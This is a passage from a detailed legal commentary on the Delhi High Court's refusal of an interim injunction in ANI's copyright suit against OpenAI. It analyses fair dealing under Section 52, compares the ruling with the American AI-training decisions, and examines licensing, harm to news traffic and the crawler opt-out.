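ANI said the condition that a copy must not itself be infringing applies to any stored work, so OpenAI could not rely on the defence if its copy was unauthorised. It argued that the condition could hardly be about computer programs, because the main clause excludes programs and an explanation cannot enlarge the provision it explains. OpenAI replied that the condition applies only to programs, because it sits between the same two commas as the reference to them.

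Justice Bansal agreed with OpenAI. He reasoned that a program may be stored incidentally along with a work, and that the Explanation makes clear this does not excuse a pirated program. He also noted that other parts of Section 52 require a lawfully obtained copy of a computer program, and that Section 52(1)(c) expressly withholds its protection from someone who knows that a stored copy is infringing. These provisions show that Parliament stated such a condition when it wanted one.

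His reading is the more natural one. ANI's reading is also circular. An unlicensed electronic copy is infringing unless an exception applies, so an exception that required the new copy to be non-infringing would protect nobody who needed it.

The judge's other argument is weaker. He said that, on ANI's reading, a researcher could photocopy a page from a library book but not scan it. That is a good reply to the claim that the scan must be authorised. But the DNPA also argued that a user must have lawful access to the original, which the researcher in the library already has, so the example does not show whether someone may copy from a source they had no right to use.

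The judge did not have to answer that question, because ANI did not allege that OpenAI had used unauthorised sources or broken through a paywall. He treated it as undisputed that OpenAI had taken material freely available on ANI's website, and held that "in any event" it had not obtained an infringing copy. The ruling on this point therefore has two independent grounds, the meaning of the Explanation and the free availability of ANI's pages.

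### Free pages, paywalled pages and pirated books

The court decided only the case of freely accessible pages. ANI says in its appeal that public availability does not give OpenAI a right to copy or store its work, according to Bar and Bench's *ANI files appeal before Delhi HC challenging denial of interim relief in*. Verma similarly complains that the court confused permission to read with permission to copy. The complaint is correct as a statement of law, but Justice Bansal held that the copying was a reproduction that Section 52 permits, not that publishing an article online licenses others to copy it. He used the absence of a paywall only to show that OpenAI's source was not pirated.

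Verma also says that the court made owners responsible for blocking crawlers, as European opt-out rules do. When weighing the harm from an injunction, the judge did mention that ANI could block its site. But his purpose test doesn't make the defence depend on whether the owner had objected or blocked crawlers.

SpicyIP infers that the defence still applies to paywalled pages, because Section 52(1)(a) does not require lawful access. It favours this result because many works needed for education are behind paywalls, and having to buy a copy first would defeat the purpose of the exception. Scaria had also told the court that the clause does not require lawful access.

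The inference goes a step beyond the ruling, because Justice Bansal's conclusion concerned infringing copies. An article on a newspaper's subscription site is a lawful copy, since the newspaper is entitled to publish it, but someone who gets round the paywall reaches it without permission. His method would probably lead to the same answer on access, because Section 52(1)(a) mentions neither infringing sources nor unauthorised access. However, the case before him involved no paywall, as he noted.

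A developer that bypassed a paywall could also face a charge under section 65A of the Copyright Act, which punishes people who break technical protections in order to infringe, although the developer could reply that fair dealing is not infringement. A court might also find the dealing unfair because the developer avoided paying for access that the publisher sells. The question could matter to ANI because some of its subscribers may publish its reports behind paywalls.

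Pirated books are the hardest case. Read on its own, the holding about the Explanation helps a developer that trains on them, because it limits the term "infringing copy" to computer programs. Nothing else in the purpose test depends on where a book came from. A developer could therefore argue that training on a pirated library is private research, just as training on public websites is.

But the judge's treatment of *Bartz* suggests some hesitation. He cited the case for its distinction between Anthropic's scanning of books it had lawfully acquired, which was fair use, and its copying of books from "shadow libraries" (websites that distribute pirated books), which was not. The IGAP Project had argued more narrowly that Anthropic lost on the pirated books because it kept them in a permanent general-purpose library, while OpenAI, it said, uses its data only for training. Justice Bansal did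 not choose between these explanations. If the source of the books were irrelevant in India, he would not have needed to add that OpenAI's source was lawful.

Citing the case as permission to train on pirated books would therefore be a mistake. In an interview for Asia IP's *Delhi HC's ruling in OpenAI copyright case shouldn't be read as a blanket exemption for AI developers*, a lawyer gives the same general warning and describes the decision as an early attempt by a court to address the subject.

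### Whether a company's use can be private

OpenAI's defence depends most on the word "private". Ramanujan argued that "private" and "personal" overlap and should take their meaning from each other, under a rule of interpretation called *noscitur a sociis* (a word is known by its companions). On that reading, the first purpose covers individuals, and a corporation cannot rely on it.

Justice Bansal cited Merriam-Webster, whose definitions of "private" include something belonging to a company, and the Cambridge Dictionary, whose definition extends to a group. He accepted that "personal" may be confined to individuals but held that "private" can cover a company. He added that "private" would be redundant if it meant the same thing as "personal".

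That last argument can also be used against him. If "private use" already covers individuals, groups and companies, Parliament seems to have achieved little by adding "personal" in 2012. Each reading makes one of the words nearly redundant, so the rule against redundant words does not settle the question. Parliament may have added an overlapping word for safety, as drafters often do.

The judge found further support in *Academy of General Education, Manipal v. B. Malini Mallya* (2009). Performers at an educational institution had staged a ballet without permission from the woman who claimed copyright in it, and the courts granted an injunction. According to Justice Bansal, the Supreme Court held that a dance performance at such an institution was "private use".

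The passages he quotes don't go that far. The Supreme Court said that the injunction should not apply if a performance fell within the fair dealing clause, and made the same conditional statement about two other exceptions. It did not find that the performance in the case was private. The decision does support the narrower claim that an institution can invoke the clause, because the court said the academy could take its benefit. Ramanujan questioned even this, arguing that the court had made the remark without considering the point. An educational institution also differs from a company building a commercial product.

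After deciding that a company can make private use of a work, the judge found that OpenAI had done so. He wrote that OpenAI keeps ANI's articles in a closed space where only the models have access to them and the public cannot view or download them.

Ramanujan accepted that the training process is private, but said the use is not, because OpenAI trains its models to produce answers for the public. Verma objects that secrecy has never excused copying, since the owner's right of reproduction applies even if nobody else sees the copy. Verma argues that the court's reasoning would let a company copy whatever it likes if it keeps the copies to itself.

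OpenAI's best reply is that the clause concerns the use of the copied work, not the resulting product. A historian's photocopies are for private use even if the historian intends to publish a book. OpenAI has finished with ANI's articles once training ends, and the product it offers the public is the model. This answers Ramanujan fairly well and is consistent with the distinction the court drew in *Jiwan* and *Tips*.

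It is a weaker answer to Verma. If "private" means only "internal", a company that buys one copy of a technical manual and scans it for all its engineers is also making private use of it. So is a law firm that copies a competitor's subscription database for its own staff. Both would presumably fail the fairness test, but the purpose test would exclude very little, and Parliament's list of purposes would matter much less. Justice Bansal could have limited this effect by relying more on research, which would at least exclude internal copying that merely saves a company the price of a subscription.

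### Whether training a model is research

The Copyright Act does not define "research". The judge again used a dictionary definition, "to study or investigate carefully". He also used *Blackwood v. A.N. Parasuraman*, a 1958 Madras High Court decision that adopted a definition of research as diligent investigation, "especially for the purpose of adding to human knowledge".

He described research as a stage that normally comes before a product and takes place out of public view, with only the result made public. A scholar does research before writing a paper, and a medicinal chemist before developing a drug. He thought training fitted this pattern. OpenAI's systems screen and organise the stored works, extract information from them and convert it into machine-readable form, and then correct the model's errors over many rounds. He considered this a form of research that generates new knowledge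 and advances AI.

He extended the word to machines using the doctrine of updating construction, which the IGAP Project had urged on him. Under this doctrine, courts presume that Parliament wants them to apply an old law to later conditions, including new technology. He relied on *State v. S.J. Choudhary* (1996), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether an expert could give evidence about typewriting under the Indian Evidence Act of 1872. The Act allowed expert opinion on "science" but did not mention typewriters, which were practically unknown in 1872. The court held that "science" was wide enough to cover typewriting.

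Justice Bansal reasoned that "research" could include machine learning, since people direct the machines and benefit from the results. For example, the Act lets a teacher reproduce works in the course of instruction, and he thought it would be "regressive" to deny a teacher that exception because it was a robot.

Verma replies that a word can be updated to cover new ways of doing the same thing, but not a different activity with different beneficiaries. *Choudhary* is consistent with this objection. The expert in that case was a person who examined documents, as handwriting experts had done in 1872, and only the object of study was new. In ANI's case, the judge changed who or what does the research.

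He may not have needed to. Engineers at OpenAI choose the data, design the training, measure the results and try again. They are the researchers, and the model is what they are investigating and building. On this view, "research" keeps its ordinary human meaning and the machine is an instrument, like a telescope, so the question of whether a language model can investigate anything doesn't arise.

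But then a court would have to decide which training runs are research. A run that tests whether a new method works is easy to classify as research. Using an established method to train a model for sale looks more like manufacturing. *CCH* treats even a lawyer's routine search for precedents as research, and most training would probably meet that low threshold. *Blackwood*'s definition is more demanding. The judge did not distinguish between OpenAI's experiments and the training of its commercial models, but a trial could produce evidence about the difference.

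Verma also sees a contradiction in the finding, because the court treated the training as private yet praised it as research that benefits the world. The objection is only partly fair, since, as the judge pointed out, researchers commonly work in private and publish later. But he considered only the closed training process when deciding whether the use was private, and ChatGPT's services when assessing the public interest. ANI can reasonably ask why the public product should count in OpenAI's favour on the second question but be ignored on the first.

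Conventus Law's *India research rejuvenated ANI v Open AI and the DPDPA* notes that India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act has an exemption for research but does not define the word, and suggests that the ruling's definition may guide how courts interpret the exemption. Bhalla and Singhal, in *AI training, fair dealing and copyright infringement by AI platforms*, describe the judgment more generally as a likely step towards a framework for disputes over model training.

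### ANI's appeal on the closed list

ANI argues on appeal that Parliament limited fair dealing to a closed list of purposes, and that the ruling has turned it into something closer to American fair use. According to Srivastava, ANI says that reading "private or personal use, including research" to cover commercial exploitation at scale widens the exception beyond what Parliament wrote. Business Standard also reports the argument that Section 52 contains specific exceptions, and that this one does not permit such exploitation.

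The judge did not dispute that the list is closed. He applied the purpose test and tried to fit OpenAI's training within the list. ANI therefore has to show that he read the words too broadly, and its case is stronger on "private" than on "research" or "commercial". His argument that Parliament left commercial use open is strong, and *CCH* supports a generous reading of research. For "private" he relied on dictionaries, an argument about redundancy that can also be used against his reading, and a Supreme Court decision that did not settle the point.

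It is harder for ANI to fit the words "at scale" into the purpose test, because the clause sets no limit on how many works a person may use. A scholar who studies a million newspaper articles is still doing research. The amount copied is more relevant to whether a dealing is fair. OpenAI cannot avoid that issue by saying that ANI's articles were a minuscule part of its training data, because, as the Federation of Indian Publishers argued, the relevant question is how much of the owner's work the defendant took. OpenAI appears to have stored whole articles.

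ANI can also point to the lack of a specific exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The Federation argued that such copying infringes without one. Verma points out that the European Union, Japan and Singapore all legislated on the subject, and asks whether the Delhi ruling is "interpretation or legislation by another name". Before the ruling, Mahajan had warned the court against borrowing foreign doctrine without Parliament's approval.

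In Canada, Geist sees no need for a special exception. He opposes a parliamentary committee's proposal to require owners' consent for AI training because it would override fair dealing, and he thinks the courts can resolve the question under existing law. He also notes that no Canadian court has yet ruled on whether AI training is fair dealing, although news organisations there have sued OpenAI. Justice Bansal therefore applied *CCH* to AI training before any Canadian court had done so.

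Both positions are defensible. If the Division Bench thinks the meaning of "research" can grow with technology, it could uphold the finding and rely on the fairness test to prevent abuse. If it thinks only Parliament can permit industrial copying, it could limit "private or personal use" to individuals and reject OpenAI's defence without considering fairness. Neither *Jiwan* nor *Tips* binds the Division Bench, because a single Delhi judge decided *Jiwan* and the Bombay High Court decided *Tips*.

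The bench could also avoid the question for now. Verma criticises the judge's reasoning but accepts that the court could have refused the injunction without it. ANI had not identified an article that OpenAI used in training, and the judge had separate reasons for finding that an injunction would do more harm than good. SpicyIP still expects the judge's provisional findings to influence later cases, because interim orders in Indian intellectual property disputes often carry more weight than their formal status suggests.

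## Whether the use of ANI's articles was fair

Section 52(1)(a) protects only a "fair dealing", and the Copyright Act does not define the term. After finding that training served a listed purpose, Justice Bansal therefore had to decide what makes a dealing fair. He wrote a test for this case with three questions:

1. Did OpenAI use ANI's articles only to train the models behind ChatGPT?
2. Does the use compete with ANI or prejudice its legitimate interests, causing actual or potential damage?
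3. Do ChatGPT's functions serve the public interest?

He answered all three *prima facie* in OpenAI's favour. His answer on harm is the most open to challenge, because it depends on which losses count and who has to prove them.

### Where the test came from

Indian judges have never settled on one fairness test, and the seven decisions Justice Bansal reviewed take different approaches. In *Narendera Publishing*, a Delhi judge drew partly on American law and asked whether the guidebooks served a substantially different purpose from the textbooks. American lawyers call such a use "transformative". The Division Bench similarly asked in *B.D. Bhandari* whether a guidebook was a mere substitute for the textbook.

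Other judges looked at how much the defendant had copied. In *Blackwood*, the Madras High Court considered both the quantity and the quality of the copied material. In *ESPN Star Sports v. Global Broadcast News* (2008), a Delhi judge took three factors from English law: commercial competition with the owner, whether the work was already public, and the amount and importance of what the defendant took. *Super Cassettes v. Chintamani Rao* (2011) added proportionality and the defendant's own intellectual effort.

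Division Benches have also disagreed about the relevance of American law. One remarked in *India TV v. Yashraj Films* (2012) that India uses the same four factors as the United States, but decided the case on the ground that the copying was trivial. Another held in *Rameshwari Photocopy Services* (2016), about a photocopy shop at Delhi University that copied textbooks, that American decisions applying the four factors have no persuasive value in India.

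Justice Bansal concluded that he was free to choose factors suited to the facts. He wrote that counsel broadly agreed the American test does not apply, although his judgment also records OpenAI's submission that four Indian judgments had adapted it. As Michael Geist points out, Justice Bansal did not use the six fairness factors from *CCH* either, though he relied on that Canadian case for the idea of user rights.

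He said instead that his factors broadly follow Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, which lets countries permit copying in "certain special cases" if the copying does not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. His question about competition and harm fits this wording well. But Article 9(2) has no separate test of public benefit, so it does not permit a use that conflicts with normal exploitation, however useful that use is.

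SpicyIP describes the result as a mixture of the first and fourth American factors, with public interest added.

| American fair use factor | Place in the Delhi test |
|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Partly covered by the questions on training and competition |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | Not a factor |
| Amount and substantiality of the portion used | Not a factor |
| Effect on the market for the work or its value | Covered by the question on competition and harm |
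| No separate factor for public benefit, though courts may weigh it under the others | A separate question |

The judge left the amount copied out of his analysis, which helps OpenAI because it appears to have stored whole articles. The Indian Music Industry had argued that copying entire works cannot be fair. OpenAI's side had a reasonable answer. The bench in *Rameshwari* allowed the copying of entire articles for teaching, *Narendera* suggests that even complete copying may not matter if the use is transformative, and a developer can't train a model on an article without copying it. The judge might well have accepted these arguments, but he didn't address them, and ANI can point to several Indian decisions that treat the amount as relevant.

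Leaving out the nature of the work probably helps ANI. American courts generally allow more copying from published, factual works than from fiction, and ANI's reports are published and factual.

### Whether OpenAI used the articles only for training

Justice Bansal found that OpenAI stored the articles only for training. He relied on ANI's failure to show memorisation and on two documents from OpenAI. He read the documents as showing that OpenAI trains its models to write new responses, not to reproduce the training text. He added that nobody had given him an instance of OpenAI using ANI's works for anything else.

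That last statement is hard to reconcile with his treatment of the output claim. He had already found that ChatGPT fetched ANI's articles from the web to answer ANI's prompts, which is a use other than training. The statement makes sense only if it is limited to the stored training copies. Read that way, it is plausible, but it relies largely on OpenAI's own account. ANI could test it at trial by asking for records of who had access to the training data and what they did with it.

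The question also overlaps with the purpose test, where the judge had relied on the same closed storage to find the use private. It adds little to the fairness test unless a developer uses its training data for a second purpose, such as building a searchable archive.

### Whether ChatGPT competes with ANI

To decide whether ChatGPT competes with ANI, the judge compared the two businesses. Besides syndicating news, ANI earns advertising revenue from its website and social media channels. ChatGPT translates, drafts, summarises, teaches and creates images. He wrote that when someone asks it about the news, it gives summaries or snippets with a reference to ANI's website, much as a search engine does. He concluded that its answers are not substitutes for ANI's articles.

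The two businesses do differ, but this proves less than he suggests. A product with many functions can still compete with a company that has only one of them. ChatGPT cannot replace ANI as a source of new reporting, because someone has to attend events such as press conferences. But a reader who asks ChatGPT what happened at a press conference may not need to visit aninews.in, and a small website might use ChatGPT to rewrite ANI's public reports instead of subscribing. Comparing the two businesses as a whole cannot show how often either happens.

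The DNPA described the purposes more broadly, arguing that language models and news platforms both ultimately aim to give the public accurate information, so the use cannot be transformative. That description is too broad, since encyclopedias and weather services share the same aim. It would be better to ask whether particular customers use ChatGPT for something they would otherwise get from ANI.

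The judge found that ANI had offered only "bare averments" that it had lost market share or subscription revenue. exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026) concludes that publishers will need concrete evidence of market harm. ANI could have offered records of cancelled or renegotiated subscriptions, with customers' reasons, or logs showing fewer visits to the kinds of story that ChatGPT summarises.

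But it is debatable whether the missing evidence should have counted so heavily against ANI. The passage from *CCH* that the judge quotes on user rights also says that the defendant must prove its dealing was fair. The question he posed covers potential as well as actual damage, and a publisher may be unable to show lost sales in the early years of a new technology. One point supports his approach, which is that ANI was asking for an injunction and so had to make out a *prima facie* case. At trial, OpenAI should have to do more than point to gaps in ANI's evidence.

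### What the American courts decided about training

Justice Bansal supported his conclusion with three American fair use decisions, although the court in *Rameshwari* thought such decisions carried no persuasive weight. One was *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which an appeals court allowed Google to scan books and show searchers short snippets. The other two were *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, which federal judges in California decided two days apart in June 2025.

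In *Bartz*, authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held that using their books to train language models was "quintessentially transformative". The authors complained that the models would produce a flood of competing works. He answered that training schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

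Judge Alsup did not extend fair use to Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, for which it had downloaded more than seven million copies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action, which makes an appeal of the training ruling unlikely.

In *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because a model can help people produce far more works, far more quickly, than a person taught to write could. He called the resulting harm "market dilution", in which the new works copy nothing protected but are so numerous that the originals sell less. He thought such harm could often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of it, and he stressed that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful in general.

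Judge Chhabria also disagreed with Judge Alsup about piracy. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries too, but Judge Chhabria treated the downloads as part of the transformative training. He did not decide a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

Justice Bansal quoted *Kadrey* on the purpose of training but did not mention dilution. This omission matters because the DNPA had cited *Kadrey* for the effect of AI training on the market for news and other factual writing. Discussing dilution might not have changed the result, since ANI had no more evidence of it than the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* did. But the omission could easily lead a reader to think that the two Californian judges agreed about competition.

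The dilution theory is disputed. In a September 2026 motion in the New York litigation over its training, OpenAI (2026) argued that the law does not recognise dilution as a harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, calls the theory "new" and "untested" and criticises the US Copyright Office for endorsing it. The theory also fits a news agency less well than a novelist. Machine-written romances can crowd out a human author's, but a chatbot cannot report on a cyclone in Odisha without information from someone who knows what happened there.

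### The American appeal that OpenAI's side would rather distinguish

The Indian Music Industry had also cited *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which Justice Bansal did not discuss in his fairness analysis. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. A start-up called Ross Intelligence used material derived from the headnotes to train its own legal search tool.

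The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, largely refused in 2023 to decide the case without a trial. He changed course in February 2025 and rejected the fair use defence, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* recounts. On 29 September 2026, two months after the Delhi ruling, the Third Circuit federal appeals court agreed with him. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) says that the decision covers 2,243 headnotes and that Ross closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit.

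Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found that Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. The appeal covered only a partial judgment before trial, so it did not end the lawsuit.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. Kevin Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a copyright owners' group, thinks it threatens companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Before the hearing,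 Kyle Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's tool did not generate text, and that it competed more directly with the plaintiff than the products of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do.

Like Thomson Reuters, ANI sells short, factual texts to subscribers, so it can cite *Ross* against the argument that factual writing deserves little protection. OpenAI resembles Ross much less, because it did not build ChatGPT to replace a news wire. The comparison would favour ANI more if OpenAI began selling finished news reports to newsrooms.

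### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

When assessing fairness, Justice Bansal looked for customers who had left ANI, but did not discuss whether ANI lost money because OpenAI used its archive without paying. ANI had raised this point when arguing about the injunction, telling the court that OpenAI paid news agencies in a similar position but had chosen not to pay ANI.

Both Californian judges refused to count lost licensing fees, as the copyright blog Copyhype notes. The usual reason is that the claim is circular. A copyright owner can lose a fee only if it had a right to charge one, and if the training is fair, it had no such right. OpenAI similarly argues in New York that the authors' "licensing theory of harm" has no legal basis.

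Thomson Reuters, by contrast, claimed to have lost both Westlaw subscriptions and a market for licensing training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). Judge Bibas accepted that harm to a potential market for AI training data could count. So American law is less settled on this point than the two Californian rulings suggest.

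The circularity argument is sound when the owner's licensing market is only hypothetical, but weaker when companies already buy and sell licences for training data. *How the growing market for training data is eroding the AI case* argues that the growth of this market has disproved an earlier claim by Anthropic's side that a competitive market in such licences was "impracticable". *AI Litigation v Licensing* (2025) notes how unusual it was for AI companies to sign so many deals with media companies while others were suing them.

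OpenAI's own agreements differ in what they cover:

- **Associated Press, July 2023.** OpenAI licensed part of the American news agency's text archive, and the agency gained access to OpenAI's technology.
- ***Financial Times*, April 2024.** The agreement lets ChatGPT show attributed summaries, quotations and links, and also covers the use of the newspaper's journalism to improve OpenAI's models.
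- **Condé Nast, August 2024.** ChatGPT and OpenAI's search product may display material from the publisher's magazines, including *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*.

ANI now relies on such deals in its appeal. According to Srivastava, it argues that OpenAI would have no reason to buy licences if fair dealing covered the use, and that a court should consider the market for licences when it decides what is fair. OpenAI could answer that there are other reasons to buy a licence, such as getting archives that are not online, a reliable feed or permission to display longer extracts, or avoiding lawsuits. The Condé Nast deal is mainly about display, so it is poor evidence of a market for training. The Associated Press deal is much better evidence because it involves a news agency's archive.

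The licensing argument is stronger for ANI than for most authors. A news agency normally makes money by selling other businesses the right to use its text, and the Berne Convention's phrase "normal exploitation" seems to cover that. In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel interpreting nearly identical words in a trade treaty found that an exempted use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners normally earn money from the right and deprives them of significant gains. ANI had also offered OpenAI a licence before suing. But it still has to show that AI companies pay for training on articles they could read free online, and the published terms of their licensing deals don't establish that.

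### What is known about chatbots and news traffic

ANI also told the court that ChatGPT's quotations and summaries divert readers from its website and reduce its advertising revenue. ANI offered no figures, but researchers have measured similar effects elsewhere.

The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The study did not assign summaries at random, and the searches that produce summaries may differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. The study also covers all searches, not just searches for news.

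Traffic figures for publishers suggest the same thing. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* reports data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. The data have no comparison group, so changes in Google's ranking or in readers' interest in the news could account for some of the fall.

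Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, used a stronger design. They found that traffic to news publishers declined moderately after August 2024. They then compared publishers that blocked AI companies' crawlers with those that did not, before and after the blocking. After large publishers blocked the crawlers, their total traffic fell by 23% and visits by human readers fell by 14%, relative to the others. This suggests that some publishers may gain readers from AI tools, or at least lose readers by blocking them.

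These studies make ANI's complaint plausible but do not show that ANI lost anything. None of them includes data on ANI, and the first two concern Google more than ChatGPT. They also provide little evidence about syndication, since a newspaper that buys ANI's feed does not find its reports through a search page.

ANI also has difficulty with causation. ChatGPT relies on retrieval to summarise this morning's news, so deleting ANI's older articles from the training data would hardly affect the summary. The judge was deciding whether storing articles for training was fair, and lost traffic is much better evidence against ChatGPT's search function than against that storage. Lost licence fees fit the training claim better, because OpenAI would have owed them for the training.

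### Whether ChatGPT serves the public interest

On the public interest, Justice Bansal described the benefits of ChatGPT's models as "considerable". He listed access to information, education, scientific research, software development, translation and tools for people with disabilities. He also said that training advances AI research, and that these aims match the commitment to learning in India's Constitution and statutes.

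Few people would deny that ChatGPT is useful, but the judge cited no evidence in this part of his analysis, right after faulting ANI for offering no evidence of harm. More importantly, he credited OpenAI with the benefits of the whole technology while counting only the losses of one news agency. According to Srivastava, OpenAI itself pleads that ANI's articles are a minuscule fraction of its training data. If so, ChatGPT would be almost as useful without them.

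OpenAI can reply that every publisher could say the same, and that a model trained on nothing would be useless. That is a reasonable reply, but if the benefits come from training on everyone's work, the court should compare them with the harm to all the publishers whose work OpenAI used. It should also consider whether chatbots will have reliable news to summarise if agencies can no longer afford reporters. The judge did not consider that risk, though ANI had given him little evidence of it.

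The benefits also depend on who can use the product. SpicyIP notes that much of the judge's reasoning assumes a free version of ChatGPT, and asks whether the law should require AI developers to offer free access or release models that others can build on. The judge imposed no such condition. A company could therefore win on public interest grounds because its chatbot is free and then start charging for it, which might justify a different answer at trial.

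American courts weigh similar considerations, but in India public benefit is a separate part of the test. OpenAI's New York motion lists public benefits under the fourth factor, alongside market harm, and the United States (2026) argued in the same litigation that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies. Since the developer of almost any general-purpose AI system can claim the benefits on Justice Bansal's list, this question will rarely separate fair training from unfair training, and later cases under his test will probably be decided on competition and harm.

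## Why the court refused an injunction, and the appeals

An applicant for an interim injunction must show a *prima facie* case, a balance of convenience in its favour, and irreparable injury. In the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. Versus Open AI Opco LLC* (2026), Justice Bansal found no *prima facie* case of infringement, which was enough to refuse the injunction. He still considered the other two conditions, in about two pages near the end of the ruling, and held that both favoured OpenAI. Those findings matter on appeal because they could sustain the refusal on their own, even if ANI persuades the Division Bench that the training was not fair dealing.

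### ANI's offer of a licence

On 3 October 2024, ANI offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million. OpenAI's counsel argued that the offer put a price on ANI's loss, whereas no sum could compensate OpenAI for a wrongful injunction. Justice Bansal agreed. Ramanujan, one of the amici, agreed in part, saying that money could compensate ANI because ANI wanted the court to make OpenAI take a licence.

This is a good argument against a company whose business is selling licences. A court can award an unpaid fee after the trial, and OpenAI can presumably afford it. ANI has already named a price for its archive, so it can hardly say that money would not compensate it.

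But the $7.5 million offer doesn't measure the loss in this suit, because it covered all of ANI's digital video, photographs and news content, while the suit is about text. The sum is also about 32 times the initial damages ANI claimed. A court could still work out a reasonable fee for the articles, as courts often do in copyright cases, but the letter would be of little use in setting it.

Offering to license material also differs from agreeing that anyone may use it and have a court set the payment later. A licensor can choose its customers, limit what they do with the material and insist on credit. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the US Supreme Court rejected both a general rule that owners willing to grant licences cannot get an injunction and a general rule that owners who win their case should normally get one. Willingness to license is better treated as one consideration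 among several, and Justice Bansal had others.

One reason was the lack of evidence that ANI had lost subscribers or syndication income. According to Legal Era, Scaria, the other amicus, had asked whether outlets such as *The Hindu* would really stop subscribing to ANI because ChatGPT provides similar information. ANI also claimed that OpenAI's use of its work limited its ability to sell AI-generated summaries. Because that market is new, this loss would be harder to calculate years later than lost subscriptions, but the judge did not discuss the claim.

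When money is an adequate remedy, a court can order the defendant to deposit a sum while the case continues. A Division Bench of the Delhi High Court did this in *Nokia v. Oppo* (2023), a dispute over patent royalties. Justice Bansal had little reason to consider a deposit, since he had found no *prima facie* case. If the Division Bench disagrees with him about fair dealing on appeal, a deposit might suit the case better than an injunction. The amount would be hard to set, though, because OpenAI has never had a licence from ANI, whereas Oppo had previously paid Nokia under one.

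### Whether ANI could have protected itself

Justice Bansal also relied on ANI's ability to opt out. ANI accepted that it could block outside crawlers from its website, both for training and for ChatGPT's search function, but the judge found that it had not done so. OpenAI had itself blocked the site. Its internal block list dates from before the suit, and OpenAI said during oral argument that it had also blocked the site for search.

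An opt-out is a sensible reason to see little urgency about new articles on ANI's own site, but it does nothing about articles already used in training. A website usually opts out through a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay away. Crawlers can ignore the file, although a site can also refuse their connections. Both methods affect only later visits. Text that a developer has already collected remains in its dataset, and a model already trained on that text does not change.

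ANI had little chance to opt out of GPT-4's training, which ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI did not publish instructions for blocking GPTBot, its training crawler, until August 2023. Before then, ANI could have blocked Common Crawl or all unfamiliar crawlers, but it had no obvious reason to. Its failure to block OpenAI counts more against it in the case of GPT-4o, because that model's training ended about eight months after OpenAI published the GPTBot instructions.

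ANI also complained that OpenAI scraped its reports from subscribers' websites, as Bar and Bench reported during the hearings. Justice Bansal answered that the subscribers could block OpenAI too, and that those who had not might have commercial reasons. They may have such reasons, but ANI does not share them. A newspaper may want ChatGPT to find its pages and send it readers, and Zhao and Berman's study of news traffic suggests that large publishers lose visits when they block AI crawlers. According to ThePrint, ANI gives its subscribers only non-exclusive licences, so they cannot give away ANI's copyright by leaving their websites open.

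ANI could require its customers to block crawlers, but it would have to negotiate that into their contracts. OpenAI could more easily filter ANI's text out of everything it collects, including copies on other sites that blocking a single domain would miss.

Justice Bansal reasoned that a claimant with a simple way to protect itself has less need of an urgent order. He did not hold that the Copyright Act requires owners to opt out, and it doesn't. According to Legal Era, Scaria had urged the court to assess whether OpenAI's opt-out gives owners adequate control. The judge relied on the option's existence without making that assessment.

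His analysis of the block list was also incomplete. If OpenAI has already excluded ANI's site, an order to keep excluding it would barely burden OpenAI. The order would have some value to ANI, because OpenAI blocked the site "without prejudice" to its rights, meaning that it did not concede any duty to do so. The court's refusal of an injunction does not depend on OpenAI's keeping the block in place. However, Srivastava reports that ANI's counsel, Sidhant Kumar, told the Division Bench in September that OpenAI had given an earlier undertaking. If that undertaking was a binding promise to the court, breaking it could be contempt, so it would protect ANI better than a company policy.

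### What an order would require of OpenAI

Justice Bansal wrote that an injunction would have "a significant effect" on how OpenAI functions, but the effect would depend on the injunction's terms. ANI wanted OpenAI to delete ANI's works "held and stored in whatever form", and OpenAI objected that this would give ANI its final remedy before the trial. The objection is sound for deletion, which OpenAI could not reverse if it later won, but much weaker for the milder orders a court could make.

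| Possible order | What OpenAI would have to do | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep blocking ANI's site | Continue its present policy | None |
| Set stored articles aside | Stop using them, but keep them as evidence | None |
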